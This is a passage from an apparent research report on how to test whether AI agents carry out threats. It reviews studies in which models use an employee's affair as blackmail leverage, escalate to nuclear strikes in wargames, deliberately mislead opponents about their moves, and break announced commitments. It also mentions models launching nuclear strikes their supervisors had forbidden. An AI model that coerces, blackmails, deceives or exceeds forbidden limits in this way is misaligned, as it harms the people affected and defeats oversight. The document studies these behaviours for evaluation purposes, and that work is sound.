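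The classifier in that study saw only the current text and the opponent's previous message, not how the negotiation ended. Other testers should also withhold the outcome, because someone who knows that the agent cancelled its orders on Tuesday is likely to read Monday's vague message as a threat, which would inflate the follow-through rate.

Veiled threats are harder to classify. The instructions for a blackmail judge in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) include subtle blackmail, but exclude cases where a model merely considers blackmail or where it reports an employee's affair to his boss to get him fired. This rule is sensible for counting threats, but the excluded report is unannounced harm, so a tester needs a second judge to record it.

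Two judges in Thomson's study disagreed about the effect of removing the encouragement to act independently from GPT-4.1's instructions in the blackmail test. According to one automated judge, the share of runs in which the model used the affair as leverage fell from 85 to 62.5 per cent. A second judge examined 25 runs from each version and found leverage in all of them. The model seemed to shift towards hints and indirect pressure, such as asking an ally to deliver the threat, which the first judge was worse at recognising. With only 25 runs in each group, that shift is uncertain.

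One remedy is to grade threats by how clear they are. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score how clearly each response showed behaviours other than threats, as 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. A tester could score threats the same way, then calculate the follow-through rate once with only the clearest cases and again with the doubtful ones included. Judges also need practice examples with known answers. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote code for their scenarios that can make a threat subtle or obvious and the speaker's tone calm or aggressive. If a judge misses threats made in a calm tone, it is probably reacting to the tone.

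### Deciding what counts as execution

If the agent threatens "appropriate measures", almost any unfriendly act could count as carrying out the threat. Researchers who study economic sanctions face the same problem with governments' threats. Morgan and colleagues include vague threats as long as the government identifies the behaviour it objects to and raises the possibility of sanctions, and they record how specific each threat was. In the valve test, the tester should decide before the first run which acts would count, and report vague and specific threats separately.

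An agent may also act late or only in part. Morgan and colleagues treat a threat as over if they find no mention of sanctions for a year after the last report, and they count any later threat as a new case. A simulated purchase needs a similar cutoff, perhaps 30 days. The tester also needs to record the date of each cancellation so that others can check whether a longer period would change the result. If the agent threatens to cancel ten orders and cancels one, the tester could record 10 per cent of the threatened harm instead of a yes or no.

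Many agents will need approval before they act. A buying agent might write "we will cancel" and then have to ask its manager. If it never asks, it hasn't followed through. If it asks and the manager refuses, the agent has tried to follow through, but the company has stopped it. The tester can have the simulated manager approve every request, so that a refusal never hides whether the agent would have carried out its threat. It would still be worth recording whether the agent told its manager about the threat, since an agent that conceals one is committing its employer without permission.

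At least two judges should classify a sample of the runs independently. When threats are rare, judges can agree on nearly all messages but still disagree about which ones are threats. Suppose each judge finds 20 threats in 1,000 messages, but only ten of them are the same. They agree on 98 per cent of the messages, mostly because both label the same 970 as non-threats. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for agreement by chance, would be only about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

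When a judge mistakes harmless messages for threats, the error affects the follow-through rate as well as the number of threats. If an agent makes 100 real threats and carries out half, the correct rate is 50 per cent. If the judge also counts 25 harmless messages as threats, and the agent does nothing after any of them, the measured rate falls to 40 per cent.

### How many refusals a test needs

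Even a perfect judge can't make up for too few threats. If an agent executes half of *n* refused threats, the margin of error on its follow-through rate is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

If an agent carries out about half of 34 refused threats, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate of follow-through runs from about 34 to 66 per cent, after a small correction for sample size. With 241 refused threats, the interval narrows to about 44 to 56 per cent. A tester comparing two models needs about 390 refused threats from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 50 and 60 per cent.

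The number of runs needed depends on how often the model makes threats. If it makes one in 80 per cent of runs and the supplier always refuses, about 300 runs will produce 241 refused threats. If it makes one in 1 per cent of runs, getting 241 refused threats takes about 24,000 runs. Follow-through is therefore hardest to measure in models that rarely make threats. If such a model makes ten threats and executes none, its true follow-through rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. A developer that has trained its model not to make threats may know very little about whether it carries out the ones it still makes.

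Replays help, but less than their number suggests. Twenty replays of one threat are not as informative as 20 separate threats, because they share the same history. The equivalent number of independent observations is roughly

*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of threats, *k* is the number of times the tester replays each one, and *ρ* measures how alike the results are for the same threat, from 0 to 1. Replaying 34 threats ten times each gives 340 results. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about 62 independent ones. If each threat always leads to the same result, they are worth only 34.

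### Prompting a model to make threats

The tester can also encourage the model to make more threats. In *From 8B to Frontier*, more permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of a small model, Ministral 8B, from 18 to 68 per cent. If they had the same effect in a purchasing test, collecting 241 refused threats would take about 350 runs instead of 1,340.

Threats prompted by instructions may not resemble the ones a model makes on its own. Instructions that permit coercion might also make the model more willing to cancel as threatened, which would raise the follow-through rate. But a model that threatens because someone asked it to might stop after sending the message because that completes the task, which would lower the rate. The test also no longer measures how often the model makes threats in ordinary use.

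A model makes fewer of its own decisions when the tester scripts more of its behavior. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, simulated agents that threaten others over a shared resource, such as a fishery. Their software wrote a plan that guided the agent's message on each turn and gave the amount it should take. This let them study how threats damage a group, but it can't show whether the model would have followed through, because the plan covered its actions as well as its words.

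A better approach is to ask the model for a threat and let it decide what to do afterwards. The tester could also insert a threat into the conversation as though the model had written it, then stage the target's refusal to comply. This gives every model the same threat to carry out or abandon, although a model may disown a threat it would never have made.

Testers can check how much prompting distorts the result by taking a model that often makes threats unprompted and comparing its follow-through rates for spontaneous, requested and inserted threats in the same scenario. If the rates were close, requested threats would be a reasonable substitute when testing a model that rarely makes its own. Otherwise, the difference would roughly indicate the likely error, though a model that rarely makes threats might react to the prompt quite differently.

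## Whether the models that threaten most also act most

In Payne's simulated nuclear crises of February 2026, the model that made by far the most threats used nuclear weapons in the smallest share of its games. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, recorded what three models announced and what they then did. His results are some of the most detailed evidence on whether the models that threaten most also do the most harm. If threats and harm did go together, testers could rank models by counting threats, without the many runs needed to collect enough refused threats from a model that rarely makes them.

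### The nuclear crisis game

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

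On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent, and then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it issued a public signal and chose a private action, which could differ from the signal. The signal included the move the model claimed it would make that turn and a conditional statement of its resolve.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to the positions held before the crisis. The rest rose from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne numbered the options from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions. The lowest-numbered option that involved firing a nuclear weapon at the enemy was a tactical strike on a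 military target, at 450.

Both players chose at the same time, and territory then generally shifted towards the one that had escalated further. A lead of five points won the game outright. Each player could see what its opponent had announced and done over the previous five turns, with mismatches marked, and the worst deceptions stayed visible for longer.

According to the paper's appendix, players saw an opponent's signal only on the following turn, along with the action it described, so a model's announcement of its current move couldn't influence what the opponent did that turn. A conditional statement could still work as a threat, because it could apply to later turns. Elsewhere, Payne describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, which doesn't fit the appendix's account.

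### More threats but less nuclear use

Payne counted 285 conditional threats, meaning explicit statements that the speaker would do one thing if the opponent did another. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34, which leaves ten for Gemini. GPT-5.2 also played more turns than the others, because some of its games were very long.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
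| Turns played | about 280 | about 190 | about 180 |
| Conditional threats | 241 | 34 | 10 |
| Threats per 100 turns | 86 | 18 | 6 |
| Games with an action at 450 or above | 9 of 14 (64%) | 12 of 14 (86%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Deliberate all-out nuclear attacks | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(A model's game against itself counts twice, once for each side.)

Adjusting for the number of turns reduces GPT-5.2's lead over Claude from sevenfold to just under fivefold. Gemini made the fewest threats and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war.

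The difference in threats is far too large to be chance, but the difference in nuclear use could be. Claude reached 450 in only three more games than GPT-5.2, and a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time if the two models had the same underlying rate. The safest conclusion is that GPT-5.2's many threats did not go with more nuclear use. The gap is too small to show that Claude is the more warlike model.

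Payne asked for a conditional statement on every turn, so none of these threats was entirely spontaneous, and some of the gap may reflect how the models filled in the form. A model that wrote "we will defend our territory" would have made no conditional threat, even if it was just as ready to fight as one that wrote "if you advance, we will respond".

The figures for nuclear use include some threats. Payne treats any action at 450 or above as tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher options are threats. At 850, a state targets the enemy's major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning. In one game Claude chose 850 as a way of "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three cases in which a state threatened a strategic attack before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If all three were Claude's and it used no nuclear weapons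 later in those games, its total would drop from 12 games to nine, the same as GPT-5.2's.

Press coverage further blurred the distinction between threatening and acting. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes models threatening nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Payne's paper gives the same figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use, so a reader could easily confuse the two.

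### Announced moves and actual moves

Payne also compared each model's announced move with its action on the same turn. He counted the two as matching if they were within 50 points of each other on the ladder. They matched on 75 per cent of turns for GPT-5.2, 72 per cent for Claude and 50 per cent for Gemini.

GPT-5.2 did less than it had announced on 15 per cent of turns and more on 10 per cent. Claude did more than it had announced on 18 per cent of turns and less on about 10 per cent. Gemini's mismatches were split almost evenly between doing more and doing less. Payne describes Gemini as exceeding its signals at all levels, which is hard to reconcile with that split.

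GPT-5.2's high match rate doesn't mean that it carried out its threats, because the rate also counts turns on which a model announces restraint and keeps to it. If a model did that on three turns out of four, but threatened an attack on the fourth and did nothing, it would match on 75 per cent of turns without carrying out any of its threats.

Claude's behaviour seemed to change as the crisis worsened.

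| Level of Claude's action | Matched the announcement | Fell short of it | Exceeded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne thinks Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. On turn 40 of one game against GPT-5.2, Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), but it targeted the enemy's cities and demanded surrender (850). *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an essay about the study, quotes Claude's private reasoning about a similar move. Claude expected its opponent to count on further restraint, and wrote that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". This reasoning is good evidence that Claude planned at least some of its surprises.

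The overall pattern is less certain, partly because the ladder's options are unevenly spaced. Most conventional options are ten points apart, so a model could announce comprehensive sanctions (30) but launch a ground offensive with sustained bombardment (70) and still count as matching. Near the nuclear threshold, one step can be 100 points, so a departure of a single step can count as a mismatch.

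Payne also seems to have grouped the turns by what Claude did rather than by what it announced. A model that picked its announcements and actions at random would show a similar pattern, because its most extreme actions would usually exceed what it had announced. Grouping by announcement would show how often Claude acted after signalling something severe. Going by the percentages, only about 45 of Claude's 190 turns fell in the two higher groups.

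### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear threshold in one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight of its games with one.

GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 in open-ended games, close to a full-scale conventional assault, to 200 in games with deadlines, which is in the range of nuclear posturing. Claude's average barely changed, from 187 to 198, and Gemini's went from 183 to 180. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines.

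GPT-5.2's change is unlikely to be luck, even though the sample is small. If it had been equally likely to use nuclear weapons in both kinds of game, a split this extreme would occur about three times in a thousand. The evidence that GPT-5.2 changed between settings is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Claude used nuclear weapons more than GPT-5.2 did.

Opponents that had learned to discount GPT-5.2's threats were unprepared when its behavior changed. In a standoff limited to 12 turns, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a recent nuclear threat and inferred that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won the game.

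Gemini made a similar mistake in a game about the survival of its regime. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional assault (80). Gemini decided that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted another conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes (725), which an accident in the simulation turned into all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 chose 725 on that turn, as it had announced, though Payne presents the choice as the model exploiting its reputation for empty signals. Its reasoning in other games suggests a simpler explanation, that it escalated to avoid defeat. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

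It's harder to say how much of the change the deadline itself caused. As Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of which encouraged nuclear attack. In one, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these instructions as much as to the time limit.

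The mineral contest is better evidence for a deadline effect, because its prompt doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 reached at least 450 in both of its games there. Payne also quotes GPT-5.2 on turn 40 of a resource game against Gemini, so that game can't have had an enforced 15-turn limit. The model was behind on territory but still aimed to avoid "a spiral into actual nuclear employment". This may have been the same scenario without the deadline, though Payne's list of open-ended scenarios doesn't include it. If so, it is the study's closest thing to a controlled comparison, but one game would prove little. A proper test would run every scenario both with and without a time limit.

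### Threats of all-out nuclear attack

Claude threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 64 per cent of its games and never launched one. These threats came with a demand for surrender, and opponents effectively refused every time. No model chose any of the eight concessions in any of the 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times.

Claude's follow-through rate for these threats was therefore zero, although some games ended before it had a chance to act. At lower levels, it often did more than it had announced. A tester would probably call Claude a bluffer after looking only at its strategic threats, but would say that it understates what it is about to do after looking only at its mid-level actions.

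Whether Claude was bluffing in the strict sense depends on what it planned. Claude wrote that one such threat "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons", which suggests it saw the threat as a substitute for an attack but doesn't show what it intended to do if the threat failed. The sample is also small. Payne counts ten cases in the appendix, and even a model that carried out a quarter of its threats would have about a 6 per cent chance of carrying out none of ten.

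Gemini launched its all-out attack on turn 4 of a game against GPT-5.2. It noted that GPT-5.2 had signalled a final nuclear warning on three consecutive turns while gradually stepping up its actual nuclear strikes. Gemini concluded that the warnings were cover for preparing a strategic attack, and struck first. Repeated warnings can therefore cause harm by provoking the target, even if the threatener is bluffing. The earlier formula for total harm omits the target's response.

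### How opponents responded to threats

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of the 285 conditional threats, or 27 per cent. The rate was 29 per cent for Claude's threats and 27 per cent for GPT-5.2's. If opponents had learned that Claude's threats were much more reliable, we would expect a bigger difference.

Payne argues that the difference appeared in how opponents judged the two models. Some of the comments he quotes support this, such as Claude's description of GPT-5.2 as a systematic bluffer, but the ratings don't. Opponents judged GPT-5.2's resolve "highly credible" 51 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for Claude and 26 per cent for Gemini. Even in the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was only three percentage points behind Claude.

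Payne attributes this to opponents trusting GPT-5.2 to show restraint. That may be right, but he defines the rating in two ways. The appendix describes it as whether a player follows through on conditional threats, and the results section as whether a player follows through on its stated objectives. A player whose stated objective was to avoid nuclear war could score highly on the second definition and badly on the first.

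The 27 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If that rate was also 27 per cent, the threats made no difference to how often they de-escalated. A threat can also work without de-escalation. In one game, Claude warned Gemini that any nuclear launch against its territory would bring an overwhelming response. Gemini could have complied while continuing to fight a conventional war. Some of the 208 threats that were not followed by de-escalation may therefore have worked.

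Using nuclear weapons didn't reliably make opponents back down either, although Payne's figures vary. The main text reports de-escalation after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, which include signals and demonstrations, and after 18 per cent of actions at 450 or above. An appendix table puts the latter figure at 14 per cent, or four cases out of 28. In his essay, Payne applies the 25 per cent figure to tactical nuclear use. Other results also differ between the text and the appendix, such as Claude's record in open-ended games, which is 6–0 in one place and 7–0 in the other. These discrepancies don't change the main contrast between the models, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

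Payne also suggests that conflict speeds up when both sides find each other credible. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, nuclear escalation began on turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two Geminis distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level on turn 1. One game per pairing is weak evidence about the effect of credibility in general.

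### Accidents and rewards for escalation

Any action at the nuclear signalling level or above had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more aggressive, moving one to three steps further up the ladder. These accidents never made an action milder. They happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks. The model had chosen 725 on the ladder in one game and 950 in the other.

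*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, objects that Payne still wrote that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000", and that his charts include accidents as though the models had chosen them. This criticism is correct. Neither GPT-5.2 nor Claude ever chose an all-out attack, though it was partly luck that no accident turned one of Claude's threats into one. If Claude made ten threats at 850, and accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, the chance that at least one threat would have become an all-out war was 29 to 65 per cent.

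Accidents may also distort the comparison between announcements and actions. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose 725, but Payne's turn-by-turn account lists its final action as 1,000. If his match rates also use final actions, some of the cases where a model exceeded its announcement were accidents. Claude exceeded its announcements on about 34 turns, and accidents could explain almost half of those if a third of the 46 accidents happened to Claude.

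The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and the scenarios described terrible consequences for backing down, such as the collapse of an alliance. Unlike cancelling the valve orders, a nuclear strike could leave the attacker better off, so some of the models' threats may have been closer to warnings.

Commenters in a Hacker News discussion, also titled *Shall we play a game?*, made the related objection that the game treats ordinary defeat and mutual destruction as equally bad, so a player about to lose has no reason to hold back. This makes GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games more informative than its later escalation. It kept losing when escalating might have helped, which suggests a real reluctance to use nuclear weapons, at least until a deadline approached.

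Another rule gave threats of strategic attack less effect on territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne concludes that the models gained credibility from their actions, not their signals. But he had already built a similar assumption into his scoring system, so the result isn't fully independent evidence for this conclusion.

*Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, an anonymous critique, points out that the study has no confidence intervals, no human players for comparison and no test of whether different prompts would change the results. It wrongly says that Claude's perfect record in open-ended games rests on three games, when the paper reports six. The objections still apply, because six is also very few.

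### Calculating the missing follow-through rate

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with action, but he doesn't report what share of refused threats any model carried out. His data should make it possible to estimate this share. He recorded 90 pieces of information per turn, including the signals, public statements, chosen actions, private reasoning and accidents. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* reports that the code and tournament data are on GitHub.

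An analyst would first have to identify what each threat told the opponent to do or not do, and check whether the opponent complied. When the opponent did not comply, the analyst would compare the threatened response with the actions the model chose over the next few turns, before any accident altered them. The analyst would have to leave out threats made on the final turn.

Vague threats would be the hardest to judge as carried out or not. In one alliance crisis against Claude, GPT-5.2 declared that it would respond with "appropriate measures" if Claude advanced further or used nuclear weapons. On that turn, Claude used a tactical nuclear weapon and GPT-5.2 went no further than nuclear signalling. Payne considers the threat hollow, but someone else could count the signalling as an appropriate measure.

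The published figures give a rough upper limit on how often a model could have carried out threats of nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 took seven actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, and at most nine more on final turns, because it reached that level in only nine games. If all 241 of its threats had been threats of nuclear attack, opponents had refused them all, and each action could carry out only one threat, GPT-5.2 would have followed through on at most 16 of them, or about 7 per cent. The same calculation for Claude gives a limit of 24 out of 34, or 71 per cent.

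These figures are upper limits under an artificial assumption, not estimates. Many of GPT-5.2's threats were probably about sanctions or conventional attacks, which it may have carried out, and Claude's nuclear attacks may have been unrelated to its threats. But the figures show how far apart the two models could be, and why the missing rate would be worth calculating.

It would also help to separate games with deadlines from open-ended ones. Because open-ended games lasted longer, GPT-5.2 probably played about two-thirds of its turns in them, including 80 turns against itself. If it made threats at a steady rate, most of its 241 threats came from those games, where it rarely used nuclear weapons, and its overall follow-through rate mainly reflects its behavior there.

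### Other simulated conflicts

Most other wargames with language models have focused on actions. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with five models and eight nations. The available actions ranged from trade agreements and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model showed some initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear options.

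That work raised early concerns about using such models for military advice, but a count of attacks doesn't show which ones the models had threatened beforehand. The same paper describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models in which some took catastrophic actions or used deception without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes that their supervisors had forbidden.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) used a far larger sample than Payne. Eight models played 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland, taking the roles of six parties to the dispute. Adl and Williams used the models' choices to estimate how much each model valued things such as material gain, respect for norms and consistency with its commitments.

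This approach could help explain why a model acts as it does. But its estimate of consistency comes from a mathematical model of the choices, so it can't replace a direct comparison between a particular threat and what followed. All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation to near its usual level. These changes support the suspicion that the wording of Payne's scenarios affected his results.

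The texts that models learn from may also encourage threats and escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about coercion and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, where deterrence depends on others believing them, and are more candid in private. Panda and Reddie offer this as a reason models escalate. It might equally explain why a model like GPT-5.2 makes so many threats it doesn't carry out, since the public record contains far more nuclear threats than nuclear attacks.

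Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models quickly, and wrote that some follow-up work was already under way. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which cites his study, covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. The most useful next step for measuring follow-through would be to run his game many more times, with current models and no accidents, and record the outcome of each refused threat.

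## Whether bluffing is a stable trait of a model

If a test finds that a model carries out 40 per cent of its threats when its demands are refused, that rate might not hold for a supplier negotiating with the same model. In Payne's crisis games, for example, GPT-5.2 behaved differently under deadlines. The best check would be to refuse the same model's demands in many different situations and record how often it carries out its threats. The closest large experiments instead compare what models announce with what they do, mostly in games about cooperation.

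### Plans, announcements and actions in six games

Shi and colleagues, in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately wrote down its intended move, announced a move to the others, and chose its actual move. Announcements were free and did not commit agents to a move. The agents then saw everyone's announcements, moves and earnings, and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

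In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner who orders it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in value and pays only 1.2 more, for a gain of 3.8, and the other four each pay 1.2 more. Each diner therefore does best by ordering the expensive dish while the others order the cheap one, but everyone ends up with 3 if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one.

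An agent breaks its announcement if it makes a different move. Shi and colleagues also measured how often the agent's private plan had already differed from the announcement:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that differed from the private plan / all broken announcements

The table gives the share of announcements each model broke when all five agents used the same model, with the premeditation rate in brackets.

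| Game | Choice | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | Go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go, or stay home | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish from a lake that can collapse | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
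| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer, or hope that someone else does | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | Put 0 to 5 tokens into a shared pool | 25% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | Effort of 0 to 5, with rewards set by the lowest | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Claude broke between 0 and 61.9 per cent of its announcements, GPT-5.2 between 15.3 and 96.7 per cent, and Llama between 10.2 and 98.6 per cent. Shi and colleagues emphasise that agents had usually planned these breaks, but the share that was planned varies almost as much. GPT-5.2 planned nearly all of its breaks in the Diner's Dilemma and hardly any in the Volunteer's Dilemma. If threats work the same way, the share of a model's threats that are bluffs will also depend heavily on the situation.

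The models differ on average, but their averages poorly predict how they behave in any single game. Across the six games, Claude broke 33 per cent of its announcements, GPT-5.2 broke 48 per cent and Llama broke 64 per cent, and Llama had the highest rate in five of the games. An analysis of variance attributes about 16 per cent of the variation in the 18 rates (one per model per game) to the model, 35 per cent to the game, and 49 per cent to particular combinations of the two. In the fishing game, for example, Llama broke 10 per cent of its announcements, although we would expect about 62 per cent from the averages for Llama and for that game. The shares of variation are rough because there are only three models and six games, and a different choice of games would change them.

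### Changes from round to round

Some rates of broken announcements also changed a lot within a game. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97 to 1 per cent by the ninth round of the Public Goods game, but rose from 10 per cent to about a third in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A one-round test would have given Claude a rate of 100 per cent in the Diner's Dilemma, almost four times its ten-round average.

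Claude's orders hardly changed. Its payoffs stayed at almost exactly 2 throughout, which means nearly everyone ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first the agents said they would order the cheap one, and later they mostly admitted that they wouldn't. The same thing happened when Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, and their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 even though nobody was better off.

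An agent can make its actions match its threats more closely either by carrying out more of its threats or by no longer making ones it doesn't mean. A supplier would much prefer the second, so a tester should report how often the agent threatens and how often it acts, as well as how well the two match.

### The effect of writing a plan

A written plan may not reflect what drives a model, and writing one may also change what the model does. In this experiment, the prompt for an agent's final move repeated its private plan and its announcement, which could have raised the premeditation rate.

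In the planning prompt, the agent also had to state separately what it intended to do and what it would say in public, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation and warn against treating it as an estimate of deception in deployed systems. A tester could check the effect of the reminder by leaving it out of the final prompt in half the runs.

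### Different counterparts

When different models played together, Llama did badly in the Diner's Dilemma. A single Llama agent that played with four Claude agents and announced first earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as binding and ordered the cheap meal when the others said they would. Claude and GPT-5.2 treated announcements as *cheap talk*, which in game theory means statements that aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs.

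Some of the results don't fit this explanation well. When Llama played only with copies of itself, the agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one in almost every round, so they can't have regarded those announcements as binding. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents.

Llama's choices varied with its counterparts, but the reason is less clear. Judging by their payoffs, the other agents appear to have always ordered the expensive dish. If so, the single Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 52 per cent of rounds with Claude and 31 per cent with GPT-5.2. With copies of itself, Llama nearly always ordered the cheap dish.

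If models interpret announcements differently, an agent's record of threats will also depend on its counterpart. Suppose a buying agent always threatens to cancel. A supplier's agent that treats the threat as binding will give in, and nobody will learn whether the buyer meant it. One that treats it as non-binding will refuse, and the buyer will have to act or back down. The buyer's record could look quite different with each supplier even if its behaviour were the same.

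### Promises the model didn't make

In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models their announcements in one-round versions of the same six games. Each prompt told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. The researchers tested every possible announcement, so all the models faced identical choices. If the models had written their own announcements, a difference between two models could have come from what they chose to promise or from how willing they were to break it.

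On average, the models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29.4 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, at 68.2 per cent. A model that always kept its word would score zero, while one that ignored the announcement would average 66.7 per cent. It would contradict the announcement half the time in the three games with two moves, and five times out of six in the three games with six moves.

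GPT-5-mini scored exactly 66.7 per cent in groups of three, four and five players. It also scored 50 per cent in each two-move game and 83 per cent in each six-move game, as we would expect if it had ignored the announcement. Most other models scored lower, so the assigned promise seems to have influenced them somewhat. The 56.6 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that models set out to deceive.

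A second model, GPT-5.1, rated how far the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises acknowledged breaking the promise. Most of the models received mostly low ratings. Shi and colleagues interpret this as models pursuing the best payoff without reflecting on the promise. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the conflict and not mentioned it.

This method can't measure bluffing, because a bluff depends on what the agent planned when it spoke, and these agents never chose to speak. Inserting a threat into a conversation as though the model had written it, as suggested earlier, has the same limitation. Either method can show whether a model acts on words attributed to it, which may be quite different from acting on words it chose.

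The study does provide evidence about another kind of stability, whether a model gives the same answer when asked again. Shi and colleagues posed each question five times and used the most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 93 per cent of scenarios, compared with 22 per cent for Qwen3-30B. Two models could have the same follow-through rate even if one was entirely predictable in each scenario and the other was closer to random.

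### Why broken promises differ from unexecuted threats

Breaking a promise and failing to carry out a threat both mean not doing what one said, but the incentives differ, so a model that does one does not necessarily do the other. Breaking a promise usually benefits the agent immediately, as when a diner gains 3.8 by ordering the expensive dish after promising to order the cheap one. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the agent worse off, as when the buyer loses 1 by cancelling its valves. An agent that cares only about its own payoff will therefore break its promise in a single dinner game and fail to carry out its threat in a single valve game.

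Other dispositions lead to other combinations.

| What the agent cares about | Promise to order the cheap dish | Threat to cancel after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | Breaks it | Does not execute it |
| Doing what it announced | Keeps it | Executes it |
| Not harming others | Keeps it | Does not execute it |
| Harming others | Breaks it | Executes it |

A tester who knows only that a model broke its promise can't tell whether it would carry out its threat, because a selfish agent and a spiteful one would both break the promise, but only the spiteful one would carry out the threat. A record of kept promises is just as ambiguous.

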